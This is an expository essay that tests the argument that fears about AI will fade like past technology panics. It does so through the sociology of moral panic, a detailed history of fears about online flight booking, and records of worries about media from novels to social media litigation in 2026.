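# Past technology panics, from online flight booking to AI, and what they predict

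## What a technology panic is, and the argument drawn from past ones

New technologies often prompt warnings about the harm they will do. Nineteenth-century critics blamed cheap novels for suicides, and some people later feared that the telephone would make its users deaf. Many such warnings look overblown today, and commentators cite them as a reason to think that current fears about artificial intelligence (AI) will fade too.

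Rich Barton expressed this view of AI in a 2026 interview for Fast Company's *Expedia is preparing for a future beyond travel websites*. He founded Expedia inside Microsoft in 1996 as an online travel agency, a website that sells the flights and rooms of many suppliers. "We've been here before," he said. Every time, he said, "we worked through the fear", and the outcome was "mostly for the better". He recalled that Expedia's biggest early hurdle was getting people to trust the internet with their credit cards. Travellers are now similarly wary of AI. In an Expedia survey, two-thirds said they would not trust an AI assistant to buy or book something for them, and just 8% felt comfortable booking directly through an AI platform.

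Barry Diller, Expedia Group's chairman, is less sure that the past is a guide. The two men spoke on stage at a company conference the same year, and PhocusWire reported that Barton likened AI to the disruptions from the internet and mobile phones. Diller agreed that AI was the next revolution but said it would have "truly unknown consequences".

### Fear and panic

A technology fear is a widely voiced expectation of harm from a new technology, whether or not it proves right. A technology panic is a technology fear that is out of proportion to the evidence available at the time. Barton's remark is a short version of the argument from past panics, which is that fears about AI are probably exaggerated because earlier technology fears were.

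Old newspapers, polls and speeches can show that a fear existed. To call it a panic, one must also compare it with the evidence and find it too large. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) points out that people hardly ever use the word for their own reaction, at least while the episode lasts. Outsiders use it to assert that the reaction is ill-judged. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) makes the same point about the word "scare", which it uses to mean a fear greater than the threat.

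Calling the present worry about AI a panic assumes that the worry is excessive, which is the point in dispute. The historical half of the argument can be circular in the same way. "Past panics turned out to be exaggerated" is true by definition, because fears that turned out to be well founded are not counted as panics. To learn anything from history, one has to start with technology fears of every sort and find out how many were excessive.

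Garland gives an example of a researcher who treated the question as open. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography on the web was a major problem. He found that it was, and in 2001 published a book calling for more public concern.

### How sociologists identify a panic

The academic idea of a panic comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied the British reaction to seaside clashes in the early 1960s between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides Cohen's description of a panic into six stages. First, people come to see a condition, an event or a group as a threat to society's values and interests. Second, the mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Third, editors,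 bishops, politicians and "other right-thinking people" take a public stand against it. Fourth, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Fifth, the authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Sixth, the condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen thought that four sets of people drive this process: the media; campaigners, whom he called moral entrepreneurs; the police, courts and politicians; and the public. He gave most weight to the media, which exaggerated what had happened, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and made the word "Mod" stand for danger. He called a group treated this way a folk devil. In the last of the six stages, Cohen allowed that the problem might be real and might outlast the excitement, which matters for any later use of the idea. Thirty years later he repeated that finding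 exaggeration in the response to a problem does not mean the problem doesn't exist.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in the first edition of their book in 1994, replaced the sequence with a checklist. They count an episode as a moral panic if it has five features:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences, and the worry shows in opinion polls, press coverage or lobbying.
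- Hostility: they come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or at least a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
- Disproportion: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the concern erupts quickly and subsides quickly, although the same issue may come back.

Not all of this applies to technology. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, but a fear that telephones cause deafness has no villain. A technology panic as defined above needs only wide concern and disproportion. Some sociologists doubt that the older model suits newer dangers at all. According to Critcher, Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that anxieties about environmental and biological hazards are global, often start among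 the public and lack clear remedies, whereas the classic panics were local and had a remedy that at least looked workable. Other sociologists reply that Ungar overstates the contrast. Worries about AI partly fit his description, though people can cast the companies that build it as villains.

Both versions depend mainly on disproportion, which some critics say nobody can measure. Goode answers them with the case of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam war. The next year the journal *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes, and newspapers spread the claim widely. A detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Goode also points out that his critics contradict themselves when they say concern and threat are too unlike to compare, because they also call concern about LSD a rational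 response to the threat, which requires comparing the two.

Goode then lists clues that a reaction is out of proportion to its cause. Among these are false reports of atrocities, rare bad outcomes cited as typical, and a failure by reporters and legislators to look for signs that the harm is actually occurring. Critcher adds exaggerated or invented statistics and a refusal to admit that other activities do as much harm or more. For example, the American campaign over missing children in the early 1980s claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year, a figure that journalists later attacked. Goode compares alcohol, which does irreparable damage to some unborn children but caused no outcry in the period he discusses, with the "crack baby" syndrome, which caused a large outcry and proved false.

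The rest of Goode's clues are about how people talk and behave. People use words such as "plague" and "epidemic", politicians propose suspending constitutional guarantees, and activists attach their own causes to the alarm. These clues are weaker evidence because people also use strong language about real dangers, and a campaigner who joins late for selfish reasons does not make the danger smaller. Goode offers them only as signs that a panic is possible or likely.

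Even the factual tests work best on harms that someone can count. Garland notes that disputes over proportion are hard to resolve because they usually concern the size of a potential threat as well as past conduct. A journalist in 1967 could have asked how many LSD users had jumped off buildings. Nobody can count the harms from an AI system that does not yet exist, so people have to judge whether fear of it is proportionate by the quality of the reasons given for expecting harm.

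### Whether a fear was reasonable and whether it came true

A fear can be reasonable even if it never comes true. A family that insures its house against fire has not panicked just because the house never burns. Someone can also predict a disaster on poor grounds and turn out to be right. Later events alone therefore cannot show whether a fear was reasonable, which depends on what people knew or could have found out at the time.

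Goode keeps the two questions apart when he remarks in passing that the press ran the drug stories irresponsibly, as "we now know, and probably should have known then". Only the second half of that phrase supports a charge of panic. The distinction is easy to lose. In the preface to their second edition, Goode and Ben-Yehuda borrow a list of exaggerated fears from the sociologist Barry Glassner. Their account of it includes the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, the expectation that computers whose programs stored years as two digits would stop working when the century turned. Their evidence that the fear was exaggerated is that the actual problems were "minor and scattered", which concerns only the outcome. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, writes that engineers had fixed the vast majority of systems well before midnight, perhaps because of the publicity, though he also thinks most unrepaired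 computers would have kept working and merely shown the wrong date. If he is right about the repairs, the quiet New Year is weak evidence that the worry was excessive.

The same preface mentions the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, which reached a quarter of the American population before officials abandoned it as unnecessary. Whether the programme was a panic depends on what information officials had when they began it, and we can't learn that from the fact that no pandemic occurred.

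### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument from past panics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies regularly arouse fear.
2. Those fears mostly proved wrong.
3. Fears about AI are of the same kind.
4. So fears about AI are probably wrong too.

The most detailed case for the argument comes from Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They review the fears that met printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures, including the composer John Philip Sousa's warning, early in the twentieth century, that recorded music would end singing as a fine accomplishment. Unlike most people who make the argument, they also give reasons for premise 3. They say printing, recording and film share three traits with generative AI, which produces text, images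 or music on request: each has many uses, gave the public a new type of content, and made content much cheaper to produce. They describe a cycle in which alarm rises and then falls as people get used to the technology, and they ask legislators to hold off on rules aimed directly at generative AI until the alarm has passed.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), James A. Lewis makes the bolder claim that AI is the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to ...". His examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and the claim in the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain four billion people, when it now holds eight billion. He believes that exaggerated fear leads to bad law, which would stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites.

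Lewis's "all" is hard to defend. Several of his cases are fears about population and resources, which are weak evidence about fears of inventions. Another is a pundit's 2019 warning that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. By Lewis's own figure, Covid-19 killed seven million in three years, so the pundit's estimate was too high but the warning was hardly baseless. Lewis also exempts nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology that has posed a real threat to human existence.

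Magid, who has written about technology for four decades, makes a milder version of the argument. His list begins with Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken memory, and runs through the printing press, the telegraph, the Kodak camera and the home computer. He notes that people ask the same questions each time, such as whether the new technology will harm children, end privacy or destroy jobs. Readers can see much the same pattern in the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old press cuttings about feared inventions. Magid asks people who feel alarmed to consider this history first, but he draws no conclusion about AI from it.

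The strongest version of the argument keeps Magid's caution, with "mostly" in premise 2 and "probably" in the conclusion, and adds Grady and Castro's explanation for the pattern. They argue that threatened industries, campaigners who need funds and journalists who need readers all gain from alarm. If that is so, loud alarm is poor evidence of danger, and those who raise it about AI need to give some further reason to think that AI differs from the earlier cases.

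Each step faces a serious objection. The record behind premise 1 may be lopsided, because anyone who searches for old alarms will find them and miss the technologies that people feared too little. Magid admits that his first book on connected technology, in 1984, contained nothing about safety, security or privacy. In premise 2, "proved wrong" covers very different histories. In some cases the danger never existed, in others people removed it, and in others the critic was partly right, as Grady and Castro concede of Sousa's complaint that recordings might infringe composers' rights. Barton's phrase about working through the fear would fit any of these. Premise 3 combines fears that have little in common, from lost jobs to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Lewis sets nuclear weapons apart in his CSIS essay, so he needs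 an argument for classing AI with the printing press rather than with them. As for the conclusion, a long run of mistaken fears would be a reason to start by giving the next one a low probability, but people would still need to examine the evidence for it, and even a small chance of a very large harm can justify precautions.

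## Online flight booking: what was feared and what happened

Barton took his example of a fear that people worked through from his own industry. The first travel booking sites raised several worries, which did not all turn out the same way. Some travellers hesitated to send a credit card number over the internet. Travel agents feared for their businesses and said that people who booked for themselves made mistakes. Customers complained about mistakes by the sites. Senators and consumer groups suspected that airlines would use the web to raise fares.

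### How people booked flights before and after 1996

Before 1996 most Americans bought airline tickets from a travel agent. The agent searched a computer reservation system, a database of schedules, fares and available seats, and made the booking there. The airline paid the agent a commission, usually 10% of the fare until 1995, and paid the owner of the reservation system a separate fee.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation and the Internet* (2003), the printed record of a July 2000 hearing, covers much of this history. Airlines built the reservation systems, the largest of which was American Airlines' Sabre, and leased them to travel agents. The owners put their own flights at the top of the agent's screen, even when a rival's flight suited the passenger better, until federal rules restricted the practice in 1984. Agents still prospered, because fares multiplied and changed constantly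 after Congress let airlines set their own in 1978, and people wanted help with them. By the mid-1990s agents sold about 80% of tickets.

Travelocity opened in March 1996 and Expedia later that year. Travelocity drew its flights and fares from Sabre, as thousands of ordinary agents did, and turned Sabre's coded text into pages that customers could click through. Both sites were travel agencies and earned commissions, but their customers did the searching and typing themselves, and no trained person checked the result.

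Airlines had good reason to encourage this. A 1999 study cited by a Transportation Department official at the hearing found that a booking cost the airline America West $23 through a traditional agency, $20 through an online agency, $13 through its own telephone staff and $6 through its own website.

Customers moved online more slowly. Online sales made up less than 0.5% of airline tickets in 1996, 4.3% in 1999 and an estimated 5.9% in 2000. The International Herald Tribune's *Game Not Over Yet for Travel Agents* (1999) cites figures from the Travel Industry Association of America, a trade body, showing that many more people planned trips online than booked them. In 1998, 33.8 million American travellers used the internet to plan trips, up from 3.1 million two years earlier. Only 6.7 million adults, or 9% of adult internet users, booked and paid online, up from 5.4 million in 1997.

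### Stolen card details

The worry about card theft came from travellers, who had nothing to gain by exaggerating it. The International Herald Tribune reported in October 1999 that hesitation about transmitting card numbers was one reason so many people planned trips online but booked through an agent. It added that searching the web was slow and often frustrating. Terrell Jones, who ran Travelocity, told the senators that many customers abandoned bookings because they weren't sure they had found the lowest fare.

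Two protections limited the danger. Booking sites encrypted card numbers sent over the internet, and federal law had capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50 since the early 1970s, so a theft usually cost the bank or the merchant more than the traveller. Booking by telephone also carried some risk, because travellers had to give their card number to a stranger.

Card theft did reach the industry. In March 2018 Orbitz, by then one of the large booking sites, disclosed that attackers might have obtained details of about 880,000 payment cards. Travellers in 1999 had worried about someone intercepting a card number in transit, whereas the later danger was someone breaking into a company's stored records. The hesitation of the 1990s was not baseless, but without figures for fraud on early travel bookings, it is hard to say whether it was excessive.

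### Customers' own mistakes

Travel agents were the most likely to warn that customers would get their own bookings wrong, and they had an obvious interest in saying so. In *Hotels, Web Sites Try to Get Lodging Information to Add Up Right* (Boyce, 2005), Roxanne Towler, a travel manager at an AAA Travel office in Columbus, Georgia, said customers often came to her after entering the wrong dates or times and finding they couldn't change them. "We basically have to start it all over again," she said. She was describing real customers, but only those who came back to an agent.

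The American Society of Travel Agents (ASTA), a trade association, also told the Senate Commerce Committee that travellers would "make mistakes", but it meant that people without neutral advice would pay more than they needed to or choose a worse flight.

The best-known booking mistakes involve travellers who flew to Sydney, Nova Scotia, instead of Sydney, Australia. Two British 19-year-olds who had booked over the internet did this in August 2002, according to a wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sydney, Canada?*. An Argentine tourist who booked online did the same in 2008, according to RNZ's *Mix-up lands tourist in wrong country*. A Dutch student who thought the fare was a bargain followed in 2017 and flew straight home, according to the South China Morning Post's *A tale of two Sydneys*.

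Some journalists blamed the technology. Corbett wrote in the New Zealand Herald that the British couple's mistake was to book over the internet without realising that there was more than one Sydney. The Independent noted that the travel business had seized the chance to remind people to use a reputable agent.

Reputable agents could make the same mistake. *Italian tourists end up in the wrong Sydney*, in Maclean's, reports that a travel agency sent an Italian couple to Nova Scotia. The travel blog View from the Wing dates that case to 2010 and lists another from 2009, in which a grandfather and grandson had also booked through an agency. *Dentist sues for booking mistake that sent him to Grenada, not Granada*, in the ABA Journal, describes a lawsuit in which an American dentist alleged that he had asked a British Airways booking agent for a flight to Granada in Spain and was sold one to Grenada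 in the Caribbean.

A few stories are not enough to tell whether online customers made such errors more often than agents did. Newspapers print these stories because they are funny, and nobody counted ordinary errors, such as booking a return flight for the wrong date. But a person who books alone loses the chance that someone else will notice a mistake, so the agents' warning was at least plausible.

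There is no good evidence of a panic about booking errors. Newspapers reported the errors with practical advice or amusement, and The Independent called the Sydney affair a "delightful story". Old newspaper archives may hold more alarming articles, but a claim that the public once panicked about mistyped bookings would need those articles as evidence.

### Errors by the sites

Customers complained about the sites' own errors, and so did hotels and competitors that wanted the business. The simplest error was a wrong price. In the Los Angeles Times' *Price blunders on the Internet can spin a very tangled web*, a travel columnist recounts booking a $90 British Airways return fare from Los Angeles to Rome on Travelocity. Within hours Travelocity told him there was a problem. After two weeks of calls and emails, the company agreed to honour the fare, apparently without knowing that he was a journalist.

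Customers of the hotel company Starwood did less well. Its websites offered bungalows in Bora Bora for $85 a night when the real price was $850, and 136 people made reservations, some for more than two months' stay. Starwood refused to honour the price, saying that doing so would have cost it more than $2 million. It first offered a 40% discount and then a rate of $275 on certain dates.

Travelocity's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it had to reject about 30 reservations a day out of 10 million a year, and that in 80% of those cases the supplier agreed to honour the fare. On those figures, Travelocity rejected about one reservation in 900, and the supplier did not honour the fare in about one in 4,500. These are the company's own numbers, and they leave out errors travellers discovered only on arrival.

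Hotel bookings produced many errors of that second kind. A guest at a Ritz-Carlton in New York asked the way to an indoor pool that a small booking site had advertised but the hotel did not have. Other people got smoking rooms they hadn't asked for, or one large bed instead of two. Boyce found hotels and booking sites blaming each other. Ritz-Carlton preferred customers to use its own website, while an Expedia spokesman said hotels were partly at fault when they didn't keep their room lists and descriptions up to date. Travellers also had to allow for a hotel having no record of their booking. Boyce passes on the industry's advice to print the reservation and call the hotel 24 to 48 hours before arriving, though he reports no case of a booking going missing altogether.

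Sites could also fail to show a flight that existed. Jeffrey Katz, the head of Orbitz, gave the Senate Commerce Committee examples of low fares that Travelocity had missed. In one case, he said, Travelocity reported that an airline did not fly to a town when it did. Orbitz was about to open as a competitor to Travelocity, but Katz also offered a technical explanation, saying that existing sites checked seat availability against out-of-date records.

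By 2005 the sites were competing on reliability as well as price. They connected directly to hotels' reservation systems, hired more inspectors and promised to help customers whose bookings went wrong, moving them to another hotel if necessary, at no extra cost. Their small print still disclaimed responsibility for much of this. The sites made these promises to keep customers, because a site whose prices matched its rivals' had to offer something more.

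### How the remedies for booking errors work

The first remedy is a confirmation screen, which repeats the names, dates, airports and price before the customer pays. Customers who read it can catch their mistakes. It did not help a German traveller who wanted to visit Australia and flew towards Sidney, Montana. His confirmation read "Sidney, US", according to Deutsche Welle's *Destination Unknown*, and he assumed the route to Australia went through America.

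American contract law gave companies a reason to provide such screens. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that a national body of state law commissioners completed in 1999, and nearly every state has adopted it. Section 10 covers errors, and the drafters' example is a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 and sends the order before noticing. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* has the same rule in nearly the same words.

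Suppose a traveller types 12 July instead of 21 July on a booking site. Section 10 lets her escape the purchase if she meets four conditions:

1. She is an individual, she made the error herself, and she was dealing with an automated system and not a person.
2. The system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the company that she did not intend the purchase, and takes reasonable steps to return whatever she received.
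4. She has not used the ticket or had any benefit from it.

A company cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can make the right irrelevant by adding a confirmation screen, because the second condition is then no longer met. The drafters intended this. In their commentary on the section, they give a confirmation screen as an example of a safeguard and explain that the rule is meant to encourage companies to build one. Once the site has shown the traveller her dates and she has clicked to accept them, she has to rely on the company's own terms and the ordinary law of mistake. Section 10 therefore does more to prevent errors than to compensate for them, and it gives little extra protection to travellers who confirm without reading carefully.

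The special right does not cover a site's own errors, so ordinary contract law applies in a case like the Bora Bora rooms. Alexander Anolik, a travel lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that under the usual test, an offer does not bind the seller if the price is too low to be believable, but it does if it might simply be a very good deal. It is unclear how far state law applies to airlines, because when Congress deregulated them it barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. ASTA's lawyer, Paul Ruden, complained to the senators that airlines used this clause to defeat customers' claims.

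Federal rules later gave air passengers a simpler protection, which doesn't require them to prove an error or show that the website was badly designed. Since January 2012, the US Department of Transportation has required airlines either to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking without penalty, provided they book at least seven days before departure.

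By 2000 airlines had already promised to hold a quoted fare for 24 hours, though Ruden objected that the promise covered only people who dealt directly with the airlines' own reservation centres. The 2012 rule has a similar gap, because it binds airlines but not travel agencies, so someone who books through an agency's website depends on that agency's policy. The rule also helps only people who notice a mistake in time, so it would not have helped the British couple, who discovered theirs in Nova Scotia.

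### Worse or unfair prices

The fear about prices was the most political of the five. It centred on Orbitz, a joint booking site that American, Continental, Delta, Northwest and United planned to open in autumn 2000. Senator John McCain, who chaired the hearing, recalled how airlines had once used their reservation systems against competitors and said it would be foolish to ignore that experience. Critics warned that the five airlines could give their cheapest fares only to Orbitz, causing rival sites to fail, and that Orbitz could then charge other airlines high fees that passengers would end up paying.

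Most of Orbitz's critics had something to lose. Travelocity faced a new competitor, and ASTA represented agents whom the airlines were trying to do without. Katz answered that Orbitz's contracts gave it no exclusive right to any fare and that his opponents simply disliked competition. Two other witnesses deserve more weight because they didn't sell tickets. Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, saw possible benefits in Orbitz but wanted the risks dealt with before it opened. Mark Silbergeld of Consumers Union also asked for safeguards in advance.

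Mead's staff had checked 20 "e-fares", last-minute discounts that airlines offered only on the web, against the prices of the same trips booked in other ways. One airline was selling a return trip from Newark to New Orleans for $140, while the identical flights were listed at $1,791 on its website's ordinary search page. Telephone agents almost never mentioned the cheaper fare. These discounts came with tight restrictions and made up less than 3% of online ticket sales, so few passengers overpaid by as much as in Mead's most striking examples.

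The gap soon widened to ordinary tickets. In early 2002 more than 20 mostly small travel agencies were sending the Transportation Department examples of fares they could not match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Travel Agents Cry Foul Over Internet Fare Deals*. One agent in Tucson found a $2,533 fare on her reservation system that cost $540 on Orbitz. The reporter then checked three trips herself, at least three weeks ahead:

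| Trip | Travel agent's system | Airline by telephone | Orbitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to London, United | $430.10 | $431.03 | $341 |
| Los Angeles to New York, Delta | $335 | $335 | $255 |
| Chicago to Washington, American | $233 | $233 | $233 |

Three trips are a small sample, but the differences are in the direction the agents described. The people who paid more were mostly those who did not use the internet. They made up about 46% of Americans at the time and were on average older and poorer than those who did. ASTA, though it had a commercial motive, had correctly made this point as early as 1999, when it asked the government to investigate web-only discounts.

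Part of the critics' forecast for Orbitz also came true. The site opened in 2001, and airlines generally gave it fares that they kept out of the agents' reservation systems. The rest of the forecast did not come true. Orbitz had not driven out its competitors by 2004, when Travelocity handled $4.9 billion of bookings, according to Boyce. The Justice Department closed its investigation of Orbitz in 2003 without bringing a case. Orbitz sold shares to the public that year, and Cendant, a travel company, bought it in 2004.

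The fear of a monopoly may have been unfounded, or the scrutiny may have prevented one. Katz had told the senators he would bring in outside investors and treat every airline alike, and he knew two government departments were examining his contracts.

### The end of travel agents

ASTA sounded confident about its members' future when it addressed customers, but desperate when it wanted legislators to act. In August 1999 it released a survey of 450 agencies in which nearly half had more customers than a year earlier. Its president, Joe Galloway, dismissed the "doomsday forecasts by many industry experts" and told the public that the internet was not eating into agencies' profits, the International Herald Tribune reported. Less than a year later, Ruden warned the Senate Commerce Committee that letting Orbitz go ahead as planned would ring "the death knell of many small businesses". The two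 statements don't quite contradict each other, because the second was about a joint venture by airlines and not the internet in general.

Officials and competitors were calmer. Bradley Mims of the Transportation Department did not expect travel agencies to disappear, and quoted Sabre's prediction that traditional agencies would still make 45% of airline bookings in 2005. Katz said that Orbitz would take most of its customers from other websites.

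The occupation survived, but the official employment figures are closer to the gloomy forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and roughly half as many in 2012. The figures come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, so they may overstate the loss if some agents went to work for themselves.

Commission cuts also contributed to the decline in travel agencies, and airlines began making them before Travelocity existed. In 1995 most major airlines capped the commission on a domestic return ticket at $50. They reduced the basic domestic rate from 10% to 8% in 1997, capped international commissions at $100 in 1998, and cut the domestic rate to 5% in 1999. Agents' average commission on domestic tickets fell from 10.01% in January 1995 to 4.10% in June 2000. The number of agency firms fell from 23,978 in March 1995 to 19,739 in March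 2000, the first decline since the Second World War.

The timing suggests that the commission cuts caused most of the early damage. Websites still sold fewer than 6% of tickets in 2000, and some of those sales were on agencies' own sites. Agents agreed. Lawton Roberts, who led a coalition of agencies, told the Los Angeles Times in 2002 that airlines had failed to strangle agents by cutting commissions and now meant to starve them by withholding low fares.

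The two causes are hard to separate after that. An airline that depends on agents for 80% of its sales takes a risk when it cuts their pay, and the risk shrinks once customers can buy from a website. Mead estimated that a sale on an airline's own site saved as much as $35 to $40. Ruden argued that airlines squeezed agents because the internet had given the airlines an alternative. That reasonably explains the later cuts, but it can't fully explain the first cap, which came before airlines had much of an alternative. The fall in air travel after the September 2001 attacks also hurt agencies.

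The agencies that remained changed how they earned money. By 2001, 88% of ASTA's members charged customers a fee, averaging $13.21 a ticket, for work the airlines used to pay for. Many agencies also moved towards cruises and other trips that paid better and on which customers still wanted advice.

### Outcomes of the five fears

| Fear | Outcome | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves would steal card details sent over the internet | Online buying grew anyway; a large theft of stored card records came to light in 2018 | Encryption and a $50 limit on the cardholder's liability, which reduced the harm without ending theft |
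| Customers would book the wrong date, name or airport | Some did, but human agents made similar errors; nobody has shown which happened more often | Confirmation screens, which section 10 encouraged, and from 2012 the 24-hour rule |
| Sites would make errors | Wrong prices and wrong hotel details occurred; Travelocity put rejected reservations at about 30 a day | Direct links to hotels' systems, inspectors and customer guarantees |
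| Prices would be worse or unfair | Many people who stayed offline paid more; the predicted Orbitz monopoly did not appear | Wider internet access and competition between sites, perhaps helped by government scrutiny |
| Travel agents would disappear | The occupation survived, but employment roughly halved between 2000 and 2012 | Nothing restored the lost jobs; surviving agencies charged fees and sold more complex trips |

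## Two long records: fears about media and fears about jobs

The first premise of the argument from past panics is that new technologies regularly arouse fear. This claim covers centuries, while flight booking is a single technology with a short history. Two longer records help to test the claim, one of worries about what new media do to their audiences and the other of worries about what new machines do to jobs.

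Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, had both worries in the early 1470s. He wrote to the Doge to complain about the printing press, which had recently reached Venice. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, he objected that cheap printed books were teaching young girls sinfulness from Ovid, and that printers were ruining people who wrote books by hand. The Doge ignored him. His second complaint had some substance, because monasteries like his earned a lot from copying manuscripts and the press threatened that income.

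### From novels to smartphones

Psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) traces fears about media from novels to social media. She uses "technology panic" to mean any period of intense public worry about a technology, whether or not the worry is excessive.

In the eighteenth century, as novels became popular, critics warned of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they linked to reckless and immoral behaviour. Radio caused similar concern in the 1930s. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that parents had already felt frightened and helpless about films, cars, the telephone and cheap paperbacks. She still thought radio was worse than earlier media, because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

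The best-known radio study came from Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, in 1941. She studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well. These are associations, so they do not show that the dramas caused these problems. Anxious children may have sought out frightening programmes, or unhappy homes may have produced both the anxiety and the listening. The addiction figure also depends on how much listening Preston counted as addiction. In another 1941 report, Herta Herzog examined the narrower question of whether a child's age made a difference to how radio affected them.

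Comic books came next. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham said they contributed to "many children's maladjustments", and his work helped bring about legal restrictions on them. Later scholars criticised his methods. Youth violence remained a problem after the restrictions, which suggests comics were not its main cause, though this doesn't rule out a small effect.

Experts disagreed about television. A US task force called television violence a major contributor to the country's violent behaviour. Earlier research by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* told doctors not to play down television's effects just because the research lacked "straightforward, statistically validated" results. Researchers had similar disputes about violent video games in the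 2000s, and then about smartphones.

Orben describes four stages through which these episodes pass:

1. People start to worry about a new technology, often because they link it to a social change that already troubles them, such as rising delinquency.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention at little cost, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. Scientists begin work on the technology without a theory that connects it to earlier ones, so they repeat old questions.
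4. The research moves too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology then attracts the public's attention, and the process starts again.

In the third stage, which is the centre of her argument, researchers usually begin by treating the technology as one thing and its users as one group. They ask whether radio makes children anxious or smartphones make them depressed. The answers are weak and inconsistent, because children differ and use the same device in different ways. So the researchers turn to particular ages, particular content and children's reasons for using the device. They also consider whether a child's state of mind might affect the child's habits, rather than the reverse. By then the field has learned something useful, but its findings are about television or games. When the next device arrives, funders want to know about that device, and few researchers have a general theory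 for applying the old results to it, so they go back to the first broad question.

Orben finds that concern about a medium usually fades because a newer one replaces it, and that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases. No refutation of Preston's claims ended the worry about radio, for example. The fact that a fear faded is therefore poor evidence that it was false. Orben does not treat the worries as foolish. She expects some future technology to be harmful and wants research fast enough to catch it.

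Her history supports a narrower version of the first premise. Popular entertainment that takes up a lot of children's time has repeatedly alarmed adults. But like any collection of old alarms, it leaves out technologies that people accepted without much fuss.

### The dispute over social media

Social media is the latest case in the series to reach courts and parliaments, and in November 2026 people are still arguing about it.

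Those who think social media does serious harm often cite an advisory from the US Surgeon General. According to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, he reported that more than three hours of social media a day can double children's risk of problems such as depression and anxiety. Sceptics point to small average effects and rely on researchers such as Orben. In 2019 she and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

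These figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that 100 of 500 teenagers who use social media heavily are depressed, compared with 50 of 500 light users. Heavy use is then associated with double the risk and 50 extra cases. Yet it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and some light users are. A factor that explains little of the variation could still make many children ill. Some disagreement remains, because 2% is five times 0.4%, and the two sides have measured different kinds of use and different outcomes.

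The two figures also don't show what causes what. Teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are depressed. Orben asks researchers to specify which use of a technology they mean, which children, over what period, how large the effect is and in which direction it runs. Much of the public argument leaves out most of these details.

American courts have had to decide cases while the research remains in dispute. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case to reach trial in which an individual claimed that social media had harmed them. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that social media companies had hooked her as a child and caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jurors found the two companies had designed their platforms negligently,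 knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. They awarded her $6 million and told Meta to pay 70% of it.

The companies had questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid. They also suggested that alleged abuse by Kaley's parents had caused her problems, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta repeating after the verdict that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed.

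The jury had to decide whether the platforms' design had probably harmed one young woman. Its verdict is compatible with a small average effect across all teenagers, and it doesn't show how many others have been harmed in the same way. The verdict is still more than a sign of public alarm, because jurors heard seven weeks of evidence from both sides and deliberated for more than eight days.

Most later cases have ended in settlements, which leave open whether social media caused the harm. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials over claims social media is hurting children?* (2026) counts more than 3,300 suits by young people and their families in California's state courts. In August Meta settled with nearly all the US states for up to $18 billion over ten years, and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled in early November, just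 before the second trial of an individual's claims was due to start. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*.

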